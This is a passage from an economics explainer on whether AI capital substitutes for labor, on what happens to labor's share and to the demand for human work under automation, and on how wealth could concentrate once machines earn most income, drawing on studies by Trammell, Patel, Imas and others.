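The available estimates for computers, software and AI mostly put σ below 1.

| Inputs | Source | σ |
|---|---|---|
| All capital and labor | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Computers, software and communications equipment, and all other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Software and all other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.39 |
| AI capital, and college-educated workers with their equipment | Luduvice and Pinheiro | 0.89 |
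| College-educated workers and equipment | Luduvice and Pinheiro | 0.24 |
| Workers without a degree, and college-educated workers with their equipment and AI | Luduvice and Pinheiro | 2.7 |

Bontadini and colleagues compared changes in prices with changes in income shares in nine industries across twelve rich countries, using averages for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They left out the information industry, which includes software companies. When they split capital into three kinds, they relied on the *Morishima elasticity*, the percentage by which firms shift their mix from one input toward another when the first becomes 1 percent more expensive and they can adjust everything they use. It was below 1 for every pair, including each kind of capital with labor. The Allen elasticity, an alternative measure, was above 1 for two pairs of capital types but also below 1 between each type and labor.

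They also simulated a much faster fall in prices. If computers and software get 10 percent cheaper each year, their share of costs reaches zero within 30 years and labor's share rises. The share reaches zero because the equation subtracts roughly the same number of percentage points each year, however small the share has become. The direction of the result is more credible, provided σ stays below 1. Bontadini and colleagues warn that it might not, because AI could change how firms combine tasks, and data that end in 2019 can't show that.

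The closest thing to a direct estimate for AI comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) add AI as a separate kind of capital to an older model in which equipment complements college-educated workers. They fit the model to American data on labor's share, the pay of workers with and without degrees, and the returns on different kinds of capital. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and skilled workers with their equipment is 0.89, and it stays below 1 in all of their resampled datasets.

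With an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, AI is only a weak complement to the skilled workers and equipment it is used with. If AI's rental price halved and nothing else changed, its income would fall by about 7 percent relative to theirs.

Luduvice and Pinheiro had no long series for AI capital, so they used investment in computers and related hardware. The elasticity is therefore largely an estimate for computers, and the conditions that identify it use data only from 2013 onward. The model also assumes that AI works directly with college-educated workers and affects other workers only indirectly, so it can't detect AI replacing a warehouse worker.

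Quality-adjusted prices of AI chips fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 percent a year, according to a price index built from chip specifications. The same researchers estimate that the AI capital stock rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, still less than 5 percent of the value of structures. The stock figures are less reliable than the prices because they count money flowing into AI companies, including through mergers, which change who owns a company without adding any machines.

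### What the Cleveland Fed model predicts

Luduvice and Pinheiro use their estimates to simulate three permanent changes.

| Change | Output | AI capital | Pay of college-educated workers relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.82 |
| AI's weight in production doubles | −1.9% | +81% | 1.73 |
| Price of AI capital halves | +1.0% | +89% | 1.85 |
| Both | 0.0% | +245% | 1.78 |

Cheaper AI raises output a little, and it raises the pay of college-educated workers because AI complements them. Output falls in the second row because doubling AI's weight makes the economy depend more on an input it has little of. Luduvice and Pinheiro suggest the doubling could represent executives pushing AI on their companies. Firms that were free to choose would normally adopt a new method only if it lowered their costs, so this result is better evidence about forced adoption than about automation.

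They also simulate taxing income from AI capital and paying the revenue out equally to everyone. The tax raises the most money at a rate of about 92 percent of that income after depreciation. At that rate, output falls by 1.8 percent and AI capital by 63 percent. Payments rise only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent of an average worker's income, because AI capital earns just 1.3 percent of output in the model.

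A payment of $12,000 per person, about a fifth of the average worker's income, would require an 84 percent tax on AI income and an increase in the consumption tax from 6.4 to 28 percent, even if the price of AI halved. Output would fall by 5.2 percent. Workers without degrees would gain the equivalent of 3.7 percent more consumption for life, while college-educated workers would lose 4.6 percent and business owners 8.2 percent. These figures are for an economy where AI is a small part of the capital stock, so they are of little use for judging how to tax capital after full automation.

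### Evidence from firms and workers

Some firm-level evidence also suggests that AI complements labor. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace the productivity gains from AI to *organization capital*, a firm's lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently. They find that workers with AI skills build this knowledge, so AI investment raises productivity through particular kinds of labor. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite French research in which firms that adopted AI increased employment, even in occupations that seemed likely to lose work. But growing firms can take customers from competitors, so job gains at adopting firms don't establish that the whole economy needs more workers.

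Other evidence points to substitution in specific kinds of work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent on online freelancing platforms, while demand for AI-related work rose.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms to track employment in the wider economy. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations shrank by 3.8 percent a year. This decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly work together with AI, the lab found no clear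 relationship between AI and employment.

That pattern fits substitution, but workers aged 22 to 25 made up just 7.4 percent of the sample. Even if all of them faced the full 5.8-percentage-point gap, total employment would fall by only about 0.4 percent a year relative to the least exposed group. The cause is also disputed. The lab cites research that finds the same age pattern in Denmark whether or not employers encouraged the use of AI, and other work that attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

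Researchers can't estimate σ for the whole economy from employment data alone. Labor's share depends on total pay, so they would also need to know how wages changed in exposed jobs and whether displaced workers found other work at similar pay. The Federal Reserve (2026) concluded in July that national output and employment data showed limited signs of a broad transformation, with real effects in certain parts of the economy.

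### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what national statistics would look like if growth were about to accelerate sharply. He called substitutability between information technology and other inputs the key issue, and his tests suggested that such an acceleration was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a project whose team includes Trammell, updates these tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs.

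| Nordhaus's sign | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Omitted: too hard to estimate consistently and on time |
| Productivity growth rises | No evidence |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Omitted: the expected direction is unclear |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
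| Productivity growth missing from official accounts rises | Omitted for now: hard to measure |

AI could raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. Firms may build up AI hardware before it produces much, which raises the ratio. Once machines can do nearly all work, each unit of capital produces more and the ratio falls.

The lab adds measures of output growth, interest rates, energy use and self-replication, for a total of twelve indicators. In July 2026, six showed no evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The count in May was seven, three and two, and it changed because real interest rates moved from no evidence to mild evidence. This matters for r because a lasting rise in the return on capital should also raise interest rates.

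The lab's "strong evidence" rating is weaker than it sounds. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, simulates what would have happened if that trend had stopped in 2010, and rates the evidence as strong when the latest reading is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations. A capital share that rose during the 2010s and then stayed high could therefore meet the threshold without any contribution from AI. The lab describes the share as continuing a long upward trend. In the June version, as quoted on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, Trammell said there was still little evidence of a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data.

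Investors are spending as if they expect AI to substitute for labor. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarizes research on the five largest cloud companies, which invested about $380 billion in 2025 and may invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 percent of American private fixed investment. These figures reflect the amount of capital and investors' expectations, but not whether the capital will replace workers.

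### Can capital reproduce itself?

Capital-driven growth requires machines that can make more machines without labor. An industry's own capital share is a poor guide, because a chip factory with few employees may buy materials from suppliers with many. The Stanford lab therefore uses the *network-adjusted capital share*, which follows each dollar spent on a product through its whole supply chain. In symbols, the share n_i for industry i is

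$$n_i = k_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,n_j$$

where k_i is the fraction of the industry's revenue that goes to its own capital, and a_ij is the fraction it spends on inputs from industry j. Suppose a factory pays 50 cents of each dollar to its owners, 20 cents to its workers and 30 cents to a supplier. If the supplier's own network-adjusted share is 50 percent, the factory's is 50 + 15, or 65 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that no labor remained anywhere in the chain.

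The lab tracks this share in electronics manufacturing, along with the highest share in any industry. Looking at industries separately matters because a self-sustaining loop could start in a few of them while people still did most of the work elsewhere. So far there is no sign of one. The share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

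Profits can raise the measure even when no workers are replaced, because a chip company with little competition can earn more for its owners. Official statistics could also lower the measure if they miss most of Nvidia's income. Even so, a loop that runs almost without labor should produce a large and sustained rise in it.

A researcher interviewed by Forethought estimated from industry tables that an economy with free labor could roughly double in size every year through such a loop. The estimate is for a hypothetical economy and doesn't measure how close the present one is to having free labor.

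### Why the labor share can mislead in both directions

In the task model from the previous section, a decline in labor's share is not a surefire marker that firms have adopted AI agents, although Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls it the "surefire marker."

In a model economy with ten units of capital per worker, where machines can do 80 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, labor's share of income is 38 percent. If AI lets machines do half of the remaining tasks, bringing the total to 90 percent, and cheaper hardware raises capital per worker tenfold, labor's share rises to 55 percent and the wage rises about eightfold. If machines can then do the last 10 percent of tasks, labor's share drops to 1 percent and the wage falls below its starting level.

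A rising labor share during a partial rollout is therefore compatible with Trammell and Patel's forecast, and would even be likely if AI capital became abundant while some essential work still needed people. Low estimates of σ are compatible with the forecast for the same reason.

A falling labor share is just as inconclusive. In the previous section's example, extending automation from 70 to 80 percent of tasks cut that share sharply, but a tenfold increase in capital more than restored it. Market power and oil prices can also lower the share without automation.

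The evidence for the forecast would be stronger if AI capital took a growing share of income in the industries that buy it, even as its price fell and the quantity in use grew very large. It would be stronger still if the network-adjusted capital share in electronics climbed toward 100 percent and real interest rates kept rising, because rising markups alone would not normally raise interest rates.

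## Would demand for work done by people keep labor's share up?

People would still earn wages in an economy whose supply chains ran without labor if customers wanted people to do some of the work. A live concert, for example, needs human performers, however well a robot can play. Trammell uses the term *human-intrinsic goods* for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. He and Patel had assumed that machines could make a close substitute for everything. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Trammell reconsidered that assumption and found that even a mild taste for human work could keep labor's share high. He still expects the share to fall toward zero, mainly because of the other things people will want to buy.

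### How human work could take most of the spending

The argument builds on the *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol, who studied the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. Musicians need as many hours to perform a piece by Schubert as they did in his lifetime, while factory workers now produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or people would stop becoming musicians. The price of a concert therefore rises relative to the price of a shirt.

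Suppose half of an economy's workers make goods, the other half provide services, and people always want the two in the same proportions. If goods workers become ten times as productive, 91 percent of workers end up in services. The goods industry makes 82 percent more than before, but its share of jobs and spending falls from 50 to 9 percent.

Under full automation, the machine-run industries employ nobody, so all wages come from human-intrinsic goods. Labor's share then depends on how people divide their budgets. Trammell's example describes a person's satisfaction, which economists call utility, as

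$$u(K,L) = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L is the amount of human work, fixed at 1. Nobody needs human work in this example. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can add at most 1. The first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human work.

Prices in a competitive market are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each by its quantity gives labor's share of spending:

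$$\frac{L\,e^{-L}}{L\,e^{-L} + 10\,K\,e^{-K}}$$

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of human work, in machine-made goods | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

At K = 10, human work provides about 6 percent of people's satisfaction but takes 99 percent of their spending. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine-made good falls by a factor of about 150, so total spending on these goods falls sharply. Trammell shows that labor's share eventually approaches 100 percent whenever the satisfaction from machine-made goods has an upper limit.

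Labor's share falls before it rises, so a decline early in automation wouldn't rule out a later recovery.

### What standard models leave out

Most growth models, including the task model described earlier, have a single kind of output that people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model, labor's share stays high only if people remain a bottleneck in making machines as well as in services such as concerts. That is unlikely, because few customers care whether a person assembled their excavator. A shortage of labor in machine-making would also slow the growth of K, and that growth is what makes human work relatively scarce.

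Trammell instead assumes that machines can make more machines without human labor, as in the earlier model of capital-driven growth, while human work remains a scarce part of what people consume. Capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades, so a model that holds their relative price constant already fits the data poorly.

Standard models also assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way. In Trammell's example, human work is a luxury. When K is 5, a person with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys only machine-made goods, while an extremely rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on human work. As an economy gets richer, it therefore shifts its spending toward human work, which a model with fixed budget shares can't show.

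Trammell's percentages cover only consumption. Investment in an automated economy pays no wages, so if people saved 56 percent of their income, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, labor's share of all income could be at most 44 percent. But people might save less. In a debate that Patel hosted in June 2026, Trammell described a robot that turns into 100 robots within a year. The return is enormous measured in robots, but if robots become much cheaper relative to ballet tickets, the owner may be able to buy few extra tickets. Measuring in tickets lowers r and g by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change.

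### New jobs and the taste for people

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*. He points out that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent did 200 years later. People found kinds of work nobody had imagined, such as podcasting, and the new jobs paid far better.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks. Displaced farm workers moved into factories and offices because machines couldn't do that work. Under full automation, machines could do the new jobs too, so people would get them only if customers preferred a person.

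Thompson argues that people would still want work done by people. He thinks listeners value a podcast, mistakes included, because a particular person made it, and that nobody will impress a romantic partner with perfect robot-made gifts. He also expects cheap AI art to make human art more valuable. As evidence, he cites app rankings in which OpenAI's video app Sora had fallen to 59th, well behind many apps built around human content. That ranking is better evidence about one product than about what people would buy after full automation. Thompson also doubts that today's property rights would survive full automation.

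The economist Adam Ozimek offers better evidence in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. He looks for jobs that survived after machines could do them. The player piano dates from 1895, but bars and hotels still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. About 1.9 million Americans still wait tables, although restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013.

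A reader replied to Ozimek that since 1900 the US population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so musicians per person have fallen by nearly half. Restaurants haven't automated the waiter's whole job, because a tablet can't carry plates. Ozimek's cases show that some demand for people outlasts automation, but not that it grows fast enough to hold up labor's share.

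The most developed case comes from the economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026). He describes a *relational sector*, in which a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. He opens with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

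Imas thinks rising incomes matter more than the Baumol effect. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. In American survey data for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much higher for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas argues that even if machines improved every sector equally, spending would move toward whatever people want more of as they get richer.

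He thinks labor's share may fall but expects it to remain substantial, and he limits this argument to rich countries. Countries that depend on commodity exports could do much worse.

### What buyers pay for a person's work

Experiments on people's willingness to pay for human work give mixed results. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed rival games on its own. Buyers stated how much of their own earnings, up to $1, they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of a basic version.

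In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for those that people designed. Games by professionals from creative industries also did worse than the AI's. Telling buyers whether the AI or a person had designed a game had no clear effect. The AI's games led by 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, and the change is well within chance. Buyers who saw no labels couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either.

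This is strong evidence against a general preference for human work, but an AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing only between games with and without human direction. They were also unlikely to feel attached to a one-minute game by a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to music or books, and say that familiarity between a producer and a customer might have more effect than a label.

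People can rate human work more highly without being willing to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a person or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

People also accept more automation when they imagine better and cheaper machines. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports on a Harvard survey of 2,357 people about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation in about 30 percent of occupations today, and in 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than a person. They still objected in the other 42 percent, but the survey measured approval, and people sometimes buy things they disapprove of.

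Imas has found a larger effect in art. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid on physical prints described as made with or without AI. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent. In the debate with Trammell, Imas added that buyers valued a unique human print much more than a unique AI print.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds support for a premium on human-made goods only in particular markets. It finds no direct, systematic evidence that human labor is becoming a status good.

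None of these studies measures how spending would change if machine-made goods were nearly free, which matters most here. In Trammell's example, human work is cheap when K is 1 but takes almost the whole budget when K is 10, even though tastes are the same. A small premium today is therefore compatible with a large labor share later, though a premium of zero across most goods would not be.

### Other uses for the money

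Trammell begins his case against his own example by pointing to other goods whose supply can't grow much, such as minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts and clear flight paths for private jets. If scarcity makes human work valuable, it makes these goods valuable too. Mining accounts for 1.2 percent of American GDP, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation for less than 0.6 percent, so neither is close to dominating the economy.

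Some spending goes into contests, where the value of what a buyer has depends on what rivals have. If every country doubles its weapons, nobody gains an advantage, and each country values a further 1 percent about as much as before. The price of a weapon then falls by no more than half while the quantity doubles, so the military's share of spending holds steady. If the largest force is almost certain to win, an extra weapon doesn't lose any value and the share can rise indefinitely. The share spent on lawsuits may fall instead, because more legal work changes nothing once both sides have argued their case thoroughly. Whether contests absorb ever more capital therefore depends on the kind of contest.

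People may also be slow to get their fill of some things that machines provide. If the value of one more unit falls by less than half each time the quantity doubles, spending on it keeps growing. Trammell's examples are longer life and philanthropy. Someone who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible might value the millionth mind as much as the first.

Such people would also have more reason to save, so over time they would own more of the economy and their tastes would have more influence on total spending. Trammell argues that one such person could in principle push capital's share to 100 percent. Imas replied in the debate that rich people have usually wanted wealth for the admiration it brings, and eventually spent it. But he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions could dominate a very concentrated economy.

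Trammell's most original objection concerns time. An hour at a concert is an hour away from everything else, and everything else keeps getting better. He changes the formula to

$$u(K,L) = (1-L)\,N\,(1-e^{-K}) + L$$

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, the best choice of L is zero, even if the human service is free. With N = 2, that happens when K passes about 0.7. The same reasoning applies to appetite, physical stamina and room in the house, since a person can eat only so many dinners. If time is the limit, wages can fall to zero along with labor's share.

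Trammell uses driverless taxis as his example. He writes that riders who prefer Waymo wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*, published by In Business Phoenix, reports that 70 percent of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, although its rides cost 31 percent more than Uber's and 41 percent more than Lyft's. People who try a driverless car probably like the idea more than most people do.

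Taxis are also a poor test, because few passengers take one to spend time with the driver. A reader of the Forethought essay objected that in much relational work the human presence is the service. The formula reaches zero so easily because it values every hour of time with a person equally. If the first hour a week with a teacher or a therapist is worth much more than the tenth, people will keep buying some of it however good the alternatives are.

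Producers could save time by making a product by machine and adding only a small human step. Trammell doubts that customers would pay much for a sweater with a single human stitch.

### Do new products outrun the taste for people?

Trammell's example also holds the list of machine-made goods fixed. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, the share of income that goes to singers is still negligible, because people invented cars, smartphones and many other things to buy. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because competitors kept inventing new drinks.

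To capture this, Trammell lets the limit on satisfaction from machine-made goods, N, rise as people or machines invent new ones:

$$u = N\,(1-e^{-K/N}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

With L = 1, N = 10 and K = 10, labor's share of spending is 9 percent. If K then rises tenfold, labor's share rises to 99 percent if N stays at 10, remains about 9 percent if N triples, and falls to 1 percent if N also rises tenfold. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly new products raise the limit compared with how quickly capital accumulates. AI might speed up both, and nobody knows how quickly new products would raise the limit in an economy where machines do the inventing.

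People could invent new human-intrinsic goods too, but Trammell expects fewer of them, because what a human can do limits the possibilities.

Using American data, Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, but that technology has favored capital strongly enough to lower labor's share anyway. Goos and van't Klooster (2026), in *Latent changes in the labour share*, find that demand has shifted substantially between American industries, but that the effects of these shifts on labor's share have so far canceled out. They conclude that a continuing decline in labor's share is not inevitable.

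Imas takes the spending of rich people today on handmade clothes, private chefs and original art as a sign of what everyone will buy once machine-made goods are cheap. Trammell replies that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, but they still spend almost nothing on human performers. Future inventions could likewise draw spending away from what billionaires buy now.

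Imas answers that services such as education, care and hospitality, which employ nearly 50 million Americans, are the right example, not performers. In the debate, he described a doctor who spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines could take over that work, and patients might still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. Trammell grants that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, spending on human-intrinsic goods may have risen a great deal.

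That concession makes the size of the relational component the central question. Today's payroll in hospitals and schools overstates it, because patients and parents have had no machine that could do the whole job. Measuring it means finding out how much less customers would pay for the same service without a person. Imas says economists have no such data and has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it.

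Law and morality could preserve some jobs even where customers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. *What will remain for people to do* argues that tasks with a moral character are one of three kinds of work that would remain for people even if machines could do everything. Trammell expects that any rules reserving the work of judges, jurors and legislators for people will be temporary, because societies that let AI do this work would eventually outcompete the others.

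### Stars and everyone else

A high labor share wouldn't necessarily mean good pay for most workers. Suppose work on human-intrinsic goods earns 40 percent of all income, and a few famous performers collect 90 percent of that. All other workers together would earn 4 percent of income, compared with about 62 percent for all American labor in 2019. If output per person were 100 times today's level, ordinary workers could still earn over six times what they earn now, though their pay would be tiny compared with the income of owners and stars.

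In Thompson's own profession, a podcaster can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so a few can serve the whole market. A nurse or a childcare worker can look after only a few people at a time, so spending on care is spread over many workers. Typical pay therefore depends on which human-intrinsic goods people buy, as well as how much they spend on them.

Demand for work done by people also depends on who has the money. Ozimek expects a surge in demand for personal services if governments redistribute the gains from AI, and he favors wage subsidies to raise pay in those jobs. Without redistribution, most of the customers would be owners of capital, who have only so much time to use these services.

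## If machines earn almost all income, do fortunes keep drawing apart?

Owners of capital have only so many hours to spend with pianists and nurses, and any return they don't spend makes them richer. Once labor earns almost nothing, reinvesting that return is nearly the only way anyone's wealth can grow. This changes what g measures. In Piketty's theory, g is the growth rate of an economy that also depends on workers and technology, and a fortune has to outgrow it to gain ground. With capital-driven growth, the economy is the sum of its fortunes, so g is their average growth rate, weighted by size:

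$$g = \sum_i \omega_i\, s_i\, r_i$$

Here ω_i is owner i's share of all wealth, r_i is their return, and s_i is the fraction of that return they reinvest.

### Why r > g is not enough

If every owner earns the same return r, then r exceeds g whenever owners consume any of their income, as in the earlier model of capital-driven growth. Owner i's share of wealth grows at the rate s_i r_i − g, where s_i is the owner's saving rate and r_i is their return, so the share rises only if s_i r_i exceeds the average.

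Suppose r is 20 percent, and thrifty owners and spenders each start with half of all wealth. The thrifty reinvest 90 percent of their return, so their wealth grows by 18 percent a year. The spenders reinvest 60 percent, so theirs grows by 12 percent. The table assumes that returns compound continuously.

| Year | Thrifty owners' share of wealth | g | r − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
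| 10 | 65% | 15.9% | 4.1 points |
| 25 | 82% | 16.9% | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 95% | 17.7% | 2.3 points |

The gap between r and g shrinks by more than half while wealth becomes extremely concentrated, because the thrifty owners' high saving rate counts for more and more in the average saving rate. In this economy, differences in how fast owners' wealth grows determine where inequality is heading, and the size of r − g is a poor guide to it. Both groups get richer in absolute terms. After 50 years the spenders are about 400 times as rich as at the start, and the thrifty owners are about 8,100 times as rich.

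If both groups reinvested 75 percent, g would be 15 percent, r − g would stay at 5 points forever, and neither group would gain on the other. Scott Alexander discusses this frozen distribution in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. That essay argues that AI will do all the work, including founding companies, and that equally good AI advisers will earn everyone the same return. Whoever is rich at the transition would therefore stay rich, and so would their descendants.

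Alexander asks what would happen if people saved part of a basic income. In his example, capital multiplies a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next payment. An owner who started with $1 billion now has $1 trillion, which is 40,000 times the saver's wealth, the same ratio as at the start. Alexander suspects that the most striking inequality might be between generations, because people born later have had less time for their savings to grow.

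Even with equal saving and equal average returns, the distribution of wealth stays fixed only if people also hold the same mix of assets. Otherwise, some owners get luckier than others. Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth and behaves the same way, but each owner holds different assets, so that a fortune's growth varies by about 20 percentage points from year to year. By luck alone, the richest 1 percent would hold about 18 percent of wealth after 50 years, 37 percent after 100 and 69 percent after 200.

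### Who owns capital at the start

*Capital in the 22nd Century* measures inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The American Gini is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all capital, which is far from true of Americans today, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as labor's share fell to zero. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

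This jump happens once, because income shifts from labor, which people own fairly equally, to capital, which they own very unequally. It has nothing to do with r and g.

Trammell and Patel expect the jump to be larger than that, because the capital poorer people own is less likely to gain value from automation. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually the family home. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make robots or chips, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich will want it. Its land isn't worth much either, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

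Stocks are a better claim on automated production, and their ownership is far more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of Americans hold 54 percent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the other 90 percent hold 7 percent. That puts the Gini for stocks at 0.9 or more.

Urban land is expensive because it is near other people. Trammell and Patel's argument about houses depends on that nearness losing economic value, as they expect it to. If customers still pay for human teachers, nurses and waiters, as in the scenario Imas describes, homes near those customers could hold their value better than the argument suggests.

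### Thrift without diminishing returns

According to Trammell and Patel, income inequality after full automation would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. They expect inequality to keep rising instead, because saving and returns are likely to differ. Rich people already save a larger fraction of their income than poor people. The forecast doesn't depend on the reason, because any lasting difference in saving has the effect shown in the table.

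Two things have limited this process so far. When the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. New fortunes also displaced old ones, because much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand quickly and take customers from established companies. A large part of the gain goes to founders and early employees, many of whom didn't start out rich. Trammell and Patel point out that this turnover ends when entrepreneurs are themselves capital that someone owns and passes down.

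Mankiw's reply to Piketty, that heirs pull away only if r exceeds g by about 7 percentage points, is also weaker here. If most wealth belongs to people who behave like his heirs, their spending lowers g as well. Suppose r is 20 percent, and every family spends 3 percent of its wealth each year and pays 2 percent in tax, which the government also spends. Fortunes and the economy then both grow by 15 percent a year. If one family spends only 1 percent, its wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and its share of all wealth doubles in 35 years.

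Some very rich people already behave like the thrifty owners. In the debate he hosted in June 2026, Patel noted that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is stock in Meta. Zuckerberg could have the company pay out its profits for him to spend, but he prefers to have it build more data centers. Imas replied that if people tire of what machines make, the return on capital will fall and the rich will consume more because investing pays less.

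A lower return would slow growth but not necessarily the concentration of wealth. In Economic Forces, Albrecht assumes that all savers need the same reward for waiting, though he allows that wealthy people might be more patient. Suppose patient owners accept 3 percent and everyone else wants 5. The patient keep investing until the return falls to 3 percent, while the others run down their wealth because that return is too low to justify waiting. At Albrecht's limit on accumulation, the economy would have stopped growing and the patient would own nearly everything.

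### Unequal returns and private markets

Piketty used university endowments to argue that large fortunes earn higher returns, and Trammell and Patel add a reason to expect this to continue. Young firms are mostly private while they are growing fastest, when only founders, employees and large investors can own them. In December 2025 they observed that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

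They trace this rise mainly to intangible assets such as software and unpublished research. Outsiders struggle to value such assets, and a firm that reveals enough to convince them may give its secrets away. A large investor can afford to investigate privately and will pay more for a share than a small investor who has to guess, so the firm has less reason to sell shares to the public. Extreme inequality would weaken that reason further, because the public would have little money to invest.

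The rise from 8 to 19 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure is the value of privately held shares relative to corporate assets, so higher prices for private companies can raise it even if no more of the economy goes private. It also doesn't measure returns. Large investors compete for promising firms, and the higher prices they pay reduce their gains. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that most of the profit from past inventions went to the businesses that used them, and that AI could make intangible assets easier to value.

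Small differences in return still make fortunes diverge. If everyone reinvests 75 percent of their returns, but large investors earn 20 percent a year and small ones 18, a large fortune doubles relative to a small one in about 46 years. With a difference of 4 points, like the one Piketty found between the richest three endowments and the small ones, it would double in about 23 years.

Different attitudes to risk can separate fortunes even when everyone has access to the same investments. Suppose a safe asset pays 15 percent a year, and a risky one pays 20 percent on average with a standard deviation of 20 points. A fortune held entirely in the risky asset typically grows by about 18 percent a year, because a percentage gain doesn't fully make up for an equal percentage loss. Borrowing an extra quarter of the fortune to buy more of the risky asset gives the highest typical growth, slightly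 above 18 percent. Borrowing more than that lowers typical growth, and an investor with 2.5 times their wealth in the risky asset typically does no better than one who holds only the safe asset.

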